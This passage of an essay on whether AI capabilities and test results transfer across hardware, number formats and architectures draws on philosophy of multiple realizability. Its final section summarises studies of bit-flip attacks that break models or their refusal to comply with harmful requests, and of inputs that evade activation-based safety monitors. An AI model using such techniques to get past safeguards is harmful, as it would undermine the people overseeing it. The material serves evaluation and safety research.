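Singh proposes that any claim of equivalence should give its margin, the result of a paired test, the rate of disagreement, the number of questions needed and the results for each question. Other kinds of transfer need some further details. A report should state:

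- the claim, the margin and the reason for choosing it, and whether the testers set it before they saw the results
- the exact weights, number format, chips, engine version and batch size on each side
- the full prompts, sampling settings, answer limit, tools and marking method, and which system the testers tuned them for
- for architectures, the training data, computing budget, number of weights and training stage of each model, how many settings and runs the researchers tried, and how they chose the one they reported
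- for images or speech, how the testers converted the questions, how well people could recover the content, and how the model did from its own transcript
- the number of questions and how the testers selected them, the number of runs, and how they counted failed requests
- how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, the confidence interval for the net change, and how often two runs of the reference disagreed
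- the result for every question, with a label that links the two sides

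## Does multiple realizability justify expecting capabilities to carry over?

Multiple realizability, the thesis that physically different systems can have the same capacity, does not by itself justify expecting capabilities to carry over. If it is true, a change of chip or architecture need not destroy a capability, but a particular change still might. We can expect a capability to survive a change of chip because both chips carry out almost the same steps with the same weights. Two separately trained architectures may reach the same score by different methods, so a result for one is weaker evidence about the other.

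### Hunger, money and computers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates the thesis with brain states in mammals, electronic states in computers and "green slime states" in extraterrestrials. The thesis became influential through Putnam's *The nature of mental states* (1975, first published in 1967). It argued against the view that every mental state is a physical-chemical state of the brain. Putnam's main example was pain, but he thought that one clear exception involving any mental state would refute the view. He considered it overwhelmingly probable that at least one state that mammals and octopuses share, such as hunger, has a different physical basis in each.

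Putnam proposed that mental states are functional states. A system's functional organization can be described by a table that gives, for each internal state and input, the probabilities of the next state and of each output. Any system that follows the same table has the same functional organization, whatever it is made of.

A language model fits this description unusually well. Its weights and its rule for choosing tokens determine the probability of each next token, so two chips running the same weights follow nearly the same table of probabilities. A benchmark score contains much less information than that table, so two models with equal scores may not be functionally alike in Putnam's sense.

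*Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) extended the argument from mental states to whole sciences. Fodor's example was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. Money can be strings of shells, dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. A physical description covering every payment would be a long list of unrelated things, and no law of physics is about those things as a group. Economists can still generalize about money because their categories group things differently from those of physics.

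Fodor also explained why such generalizations have exceptions. Suppose a law of economics or psychology states that *S*₁ leads to *S*₂, and that *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the physical states that can realize *S*₁. The law holds without exception if

*P*₁ → *P*₁\*, *P*₂ → *P*₂\*, …, *P*ₙ → *P*ₙ\*

where each starred state realizes *S*₂. If one realizer of *S*₁ leads somewhere else, the law has an exception, and a lower-level science can explain it. The compiler fault on Anthropic's TPU servers is a good example. A model with the same weights should answer equally well on any server. Engineers explained the exception in terms of number formats and compiled code, and the generalization remained useful for servers without the fault.

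### Kim's argument from jade

Fodor's account requires that we can use what we learn about some cases of money, or of a mental state, to draw conclusions about others. Philosophers call a category that allows this projectible. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, gives an example. If ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis, it will probably help the next arthritis patient. All 50,000 also belong to the category "people with arthritis or lupus", but that category is not projectible, because their improvement is no evidence that ibuprofen helps people with lupus.

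Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, argued that multiply realized states have the same problem. His example was jade, which is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose that thousands of pieces of jade have all been green, and that we then discover they were all jadeite. We would have no evidence about the colour of nephrite, although nephrite is jade too. His argument can be set out as follows:

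1. A state *M* has physically different realizers, *P*₁ in some systems and *P*₂ in others.
2. Whenever *M* occurs, it has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it on that occasion.
3. A scientific kind groups together things with similar causal powers.
4. *P*₁ and *P*₂ have different causal powers.
5. Cases of *M* therefore differ in their causal powers, *M* is not a scientific kind, and findings about *P*₁ give no ground for conclusions about *P*₂.
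6. Only narrower kinds remain, such as *M* in systems with *P*₁, and these can support predictions.

Kim did not deny that mental states are multiply realized, but he thought his opponents had missed what would follow from this. In his view, a law can link a mental state to a physical state within one type of structure, such as the human brain, but scientists have to look for new laws when they study another type.

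A tester who applies a result to a new substrate is making the inference that Kim rejected. Suppose researchers find that a hundred transformers can all retrieve a phone number from 32,000 tokens of text, and conclude that language models can do this. Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent language model, failed almost completely at retrieval from inputs of that length. For exact recall, the category "language model" is much like jade, in that findings about one kind of member may not hold for another.

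### Replies to Kim

*Emergence Unscathed*, by McClamrock, rejects Kim's conclusion that multiply realizable psychological kinds would be "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". Fodor replied to Kim in 1997, arguing that jade is two minerals with one name, whereas a functional kind is defined by what its members do, so they can behave alike despite their different materials. He accepted that he could not explain why such regularities exist. His reply is not much help to a tester, who needs some reason to expect a regularity in a new case.

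Block offers one possible reason, which he calls the Disney Principle. In a cartoon a teacup can talk, but in reality the laws of nature limit how anything that talks can be built. If only a few designs can do a job, the systems that do it will probably share more than the ability to do it. Researchers have found some evidence of this in language models. For example, Transformers and Mamba models learned similar circuits for repeating an earlier pattern.

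Selection is another possible reason to expect capabilities to carry over. The philosopher David Papineau has argued that differently built things can obey the same law because some process selected them for the same effect. Natural selection does this to animals, and training does something similar to neural networks. Developers train transformers and recurrent networks to predict the same kinds of text, so we should expect the two to be alike in whatever the training rewarded and less alike in what it rarely tested.

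The results for architectures fit this fairly well, since transformers and hybrids differ little on general knowledge but much more in tracking variables through long programs. However, selection can't remove a hard limit, such as the one a fixed memory places on recall.

It also isn't clear where Kim's narrowing should stop. Kim accepted that the physical basis of a state might change even within one organism over time. Block notes that if human thought turns out to be multiply realized, the reductionist can retreat to "Ned-thought", the thought of one particular person. A tester who kept narrowing in this way would need separate results for every chip, batch size and software version, and could hardly draw conclusions about tomorrow's requests from today's. Yet when Pape and colleagues changed the chip and kept the engine, scores on the school mathematics test GSM8K moved by less than a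 point. Physical differences therefore block the inference that a capability carries over only if they affect the result in question.

Projectibility therefore depends on both the category and the particular claim. Merrill and colleagues fitted the same formula for prediction error to transformers and hybrids, with different constants. That is a substantial generalization about two designs with different mechanisms, so Kim's conclusion is too strong. His argument is still useful in practice. If a category may contain two groups that differ in relevant ways, the tester should sample both before generalizing.

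### Corkscrews and relevant differences

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale questioned whether multiple realization is as common as philosophers suppose. They argued that it looks common because philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Philosophers apply "hungry" to both an octopus and a person, but take "the same brain state" to require a match in every physical detail. Neuroscientists are less strict. They identify corresponding brain areas in different species and use animal brains as models of human ones.

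Comparisons of AI systems can have the same mismatch, with the capability described very broadly ("solves school mathematics problems") and the hardware very narrowly ("runs in BF16 on four A100s"). If we describe the hardware just as broadly, as digital chips that multiply matrices, an NVIDIA H100 and an AMD MI300X are the same kind of hardware. If we describe the capability more narrowly, by which questions the model gets right, even changing the inference engine makes a small difference. People who disagree about whether a capability is the same on two chips may just be describing it at different levels of detail.

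In *Multiple Realizations* (2000), Lawrence Shapiro argued that two realizations count as different only if they differ in ways that matter to how they do the job. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are not different realizations, because both metals are rigid enough and nothing else about them matters for pulling a cork. A waiter's corkscrew and one with two levers are different realizations, because they remove the cork by different mechanisms. Shapiro concluded that Fodor faces a dilemma. Either the realizers don't differ in relevant ways, and there is no multiple realization, or they do, and there may be little to say about both beyond the dull fact that they remove corks.

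By this test, two correctly working chips running the same weights are like the steel and aluminium corkscrews. They perform the same matrix multiplications in the same order of layers, and differ mainly in how they group and round the additions. We can expect the capability to transfer because the mechanism is the same, so we hardly need multiple realizability to justify this. The analogy is imperfect because rounding can change an individual answer, while the choice of metal doesn't change which corks come out. If the serving software has a fault, one of the steps that matter is different, and we no longer have this reason to expect equal scores.

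Two separately trained architectures are more like the waiter's and the two-lever corkscrews, which do the same job by different mechanisms. Attention and recurrent layers look up an item in a list differently, so both may answer correctly on a short list but only one on a long list. Shapiro's worry that nothing interesting would be true of both is too pessimistic here, because the same formula for prediction error applies to both. But we can't use a good result for one design to predict the list length at which the other will fail.

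Models can differ in this way even when they all score perfectly. *The Clock and the Pizza*, a 2023 paper by Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas, examined small transformers that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. The models represented each number as a point on a circle. One model, which used ordinary attention, added the two angles, as one adds hours on a clock. Another, whose attention weights were held constant, took the point midway between the two inputs and checked which slice of the circle it lay in.

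If the inputs are at angles *α* and *β*, their midpoint is at a distance of

|cos((*α* − *β*)/2)|

from the centre of a circle with radius 1. When the two points are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices are narrow and hard to tell apart. The networks can combine several circles to make up for this, and both models answered every question correctly. Coarser rounding might nevertheless affect the second method more on such pairs, which the perfect scores would not have revealed.

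### Five meanings of "the same computation"

Computation might be a special case, since programs run on many machines. Miłkowski tests this in *Computation and Multiple Realizability* by comparing two IBM computers, the 709, which used vacuum tubes, and its successor, the 7090, which used transistors. They had the same logical design and ran the same programs, but the 7090 was about six times faster, took up half the space and used 70 percent less power.

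Miłkowski distinguishes five things that people may mean by a computer's computational capacity. The table gives his verdict on the IBM machines and applies the same distinctions to language models:

| What has to match | IBM 709 and 7090 | Same weights on two working chips | Transformer and recurrent network with equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for every input | Same | Same, apart from rounding | Usually different |
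| Sequence of mathematical steps | Same | Same, apart from the order of some additions | Different |
| Abstract causal structure | Same | Same down to the level of the kernels | Different |
| Connections to other devices | Same | Depends on the server | Depends on the server |
| Physical implementation, including speed and breakdowns | Different | Different | Different |

Miłkowski concludes that the IBM computers are not a case of multiple realization in any of the five senses. If speed and breakdowns count, the two machines have different capacities. Otherwise, tubes and transistors do the same job in the same kind of circuit, and the difference between them is as irrelevant as an extra thread on a corkscrew. He accepts some cases as genuine, such as an Intel computer running a program that imitates a PowerPC computer, because the Intel machine needs an extra layer of organization to do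 it.

He recommends a less demanding idea, organizational invariance, which he takes from the philosopher David Chalmers. A property is organizationally invariant if it survives every change that preserves the pattern of causal interactions among a system's parts. For example, if an engineer replaced some of the tubes in an IBM 709 with transistors and suitable connecting circuits, it would still run the same programs. This idea gives a good reason to expect transfer when an engineer copies weights to another chip, but not when researchers train a new architecture, because that changes the pattern.

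Gualtiero Piccinini makes the related claim that computation is medium-independent. Corkscrews and mousetraps can vary in design, but they all need certain physical properties because they have to act on corks or mice. A computation needs only parts that can take enough distinct states and affect one another in the right way, so voltages or gears will do. For this reason, Piccinini considers medium independence a stronger condition than multiple realizability.

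None of these claims guarantees that another medium will do the work quickly, cheaply or accurately enough. A model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A person who did one a second on paper, without sleep or mistakes, would follow the same procedure as a GPU but take about 500 years to produce the first token. The two are equivalent in the abstract description, but the person would be too slow to answer a question in practice. Errors are a similar problem, because the description may use exact numbers, while any real machine has to round them or, on an analog chip, tolerate noise.

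### Practical medium dependence

Chirimuuta's account in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* centres on such practical limits. She counts a system's functionality as practically medium-independent if there is a formal description of the system that accounts for everything it is known to be able to do, and that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material. A description detailed enough to cover all those abilities may take too many resources to implement, and simplifying it may leave some of them out.

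Chirimuuta argues that brains are medium-dependent in practice because medium independence is wasteful. Suppose you use your forearm to send signals. If you allow only two positions, up and down, each signal carries one bit, and a flag or a lamp could replace the arm. If you use every angle that an observer can distinguish, each signal carries much more, but the code depends on how an arm moves. Evolution had to economize on energy and materials, so it should have favoured codes that exploit the properties of living cells, including their chemistry. A computer that imitated all this chemistry would need enormous resources. She cites an estimate that the brain runs on about 17 watts and a large computing cluster on about 2 megawatts, or almost 120,000 times as much.

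The philosopher Zoe Drayson has replied that earlier versions of this argument rest on a misunderstanding of medium independence. Brains do use the physical properties of neurons, just as computers use those of silicon, but a computation is still defined without reference to either. This is a fair defence of the general claim, but it doesn't address Chirimuuta's question of whether running the same computation in another material would be practical.

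Two other objections seem more damaging. The first is that copying a brain's processes is only one way to match what a person can do. A calculator divides without imitating a person's neurons. Chirimuuta allows that artificial networks may have an "alien form of information processing", so her argument supports limits on how closely they can copy the brain much more than limits on which tasks they can perform.

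The second is that evolution has to favour reliability as well as economy. A code that depended on every physical detail would fail when a cell died or the temperature changed, as Thompson's evolved circuit did outside a narrow range of temperatures. Chirimuuta accepts that noise limits how far a system can exploit its medium. How far brains do so is a question for neuroscience that the general argument about economy can't settle.

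Her argument does not count against transfer between ordinary chips. A fundamentally different material, for her, means something like living cells instead of inorganic ones, so NVIDIA and Google chips count as the same medium. She also thinks that existing digital computers, and most analog ones, are practically medium-independent, though she adds in a note that deep learning may be an exception because it is feasible only on specialized hardware.

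The trade-off she describes appears on a smaller scale in analog chips, which save energy but can make a copied model less accurate. Digital chips use energy to keep their signals distinct, which is much of the reason copied weights work so well on them.

### What neural networks add to the debate

For decades, the main examples of minds in other materials came from thought experiments. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) argues that deep neural networks are now the most plausible man-made realizations of sophisticated cognitive abilities, such as recognizing objects and processing language. The paper uses this against Bechtel and Mundale. The concept of a brain area can be stretched to cover several species, but if it also has to cover an artificial network, it becomes purely functional, and multiple realization returns at the level of the brain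 area.

This reply works only if the network has the same capacity as the person. A similar score does not establish that, as the two methods of adding numbers illustrate. McGrath and Russin accept that it will take more detailed work to show that a specific network has a specific human capacity.

McGrath and Russin's other argument, which is more useful to testers, is that physical details may help us discover how the mind works even if mental categories can't be reduced to physical ones. This counters an inference philosophers have often drawn from multiple realizability, that psychologists can ignore the brain just as a programmer can ignore the hardware. Chess can be played with wooden pieces or with coconuts, so no shape or size defines a pawn. But someone who didn't know the rules could learn a lot from seeing that the eight pieces in the front row look alike.

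A tester who wants to predict whether a capability will transfer should look at how the first system produces it. Before converting a transformer, for example, Bick and colleagues identified the few attention heads its recall depended on. They could not have learned from the transformer's scores alone which heads to keep.

### Are safety findings tied to a substrate?

Some AI safety researchers argue that findings about a model's safety are especially sensitive to its substrate. Much safety work tries to identify the internal structures that produce harmful behaviour. It assumes that future systems will have similar structures and that these structures reliably predict behaviour. New architectures, added tools and networks that can produce the same behaviour in several ways could each undermine these assumptions.

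*GPUHammer*, a 2025 study of attacks on graphics memory, is the clearest hardware example offered for this view. An attacker who repeatedly reads some rows of memory can change bits in neighbouring rows. The researchers changed eight bits this way on an NVIDIA A6000 and used such changes to reduce the accuracy of image-recognition models from between 56 and 80 percent to below 0.1 percent. The same technique changed no bits on an RTX 3080 or an A100. A finding that a model is hard to sabotage therefore applies only to the hardware and settings tested. But accuracy falls only if someone carries out the attack, so the study gives no reason to doubt an ordinary test result from any of these chips.

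The same change of number format can preserve one safety finding and alter another. In 2025 Zahran and colleagues looked for small sets of bits that an attacker could change to make a language model comply with harmful requests. With up to 25 bits changed, the attacks succeeded less than 20 percent of the time on models in an 8-bit floating-point format, while models in FP16 and a 4-bit integer format were much easier to break. When the researchers attacked a model in FP16 and then converted it to 8 bits, the attack remained almost as effective, but conversion to 4 bits weakened it considerably.

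Other examples involve no change of substrate. In 2024 Bailey and colleagues tested monitors that check a model's internal values for signs of harmful output. They found inputs that made the model produce harmful output while its internal values looked harmless, and the attack kept working through more than 70 rounds of retraining the monitor. *The Hydra Effect*, from 2023, describes a language model whose later layers largely compensated when researchers disabled an earlier one. Both results are evidence of multiple realization inside a single network, and a good reason to distrust a monitor that looks for one internal pattern, even if the chip and the architecture never change.

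The claim is therefore better supported for findings about a model's internal workings or its resistance to tampering than for findings about its ordinary behaviour. Behaviour can change too. Simulated analog noise made Phi-3-mini refuse fewer harmful requests, and the choice of inference engine affected how often attacks on one DeepSeek model worked. But the noise lowered Phi-3-mini's mathematics score more than its refusal rate, so there is little sign that safety is generally more fragile than other capabilities. Researchers also can't use these examples to estimate how often safety findings fail to transfer, because people chose them to illustrate failures. They would have to repeat a broad set of safety tests across many substrates and also report the cases where nothing changed.
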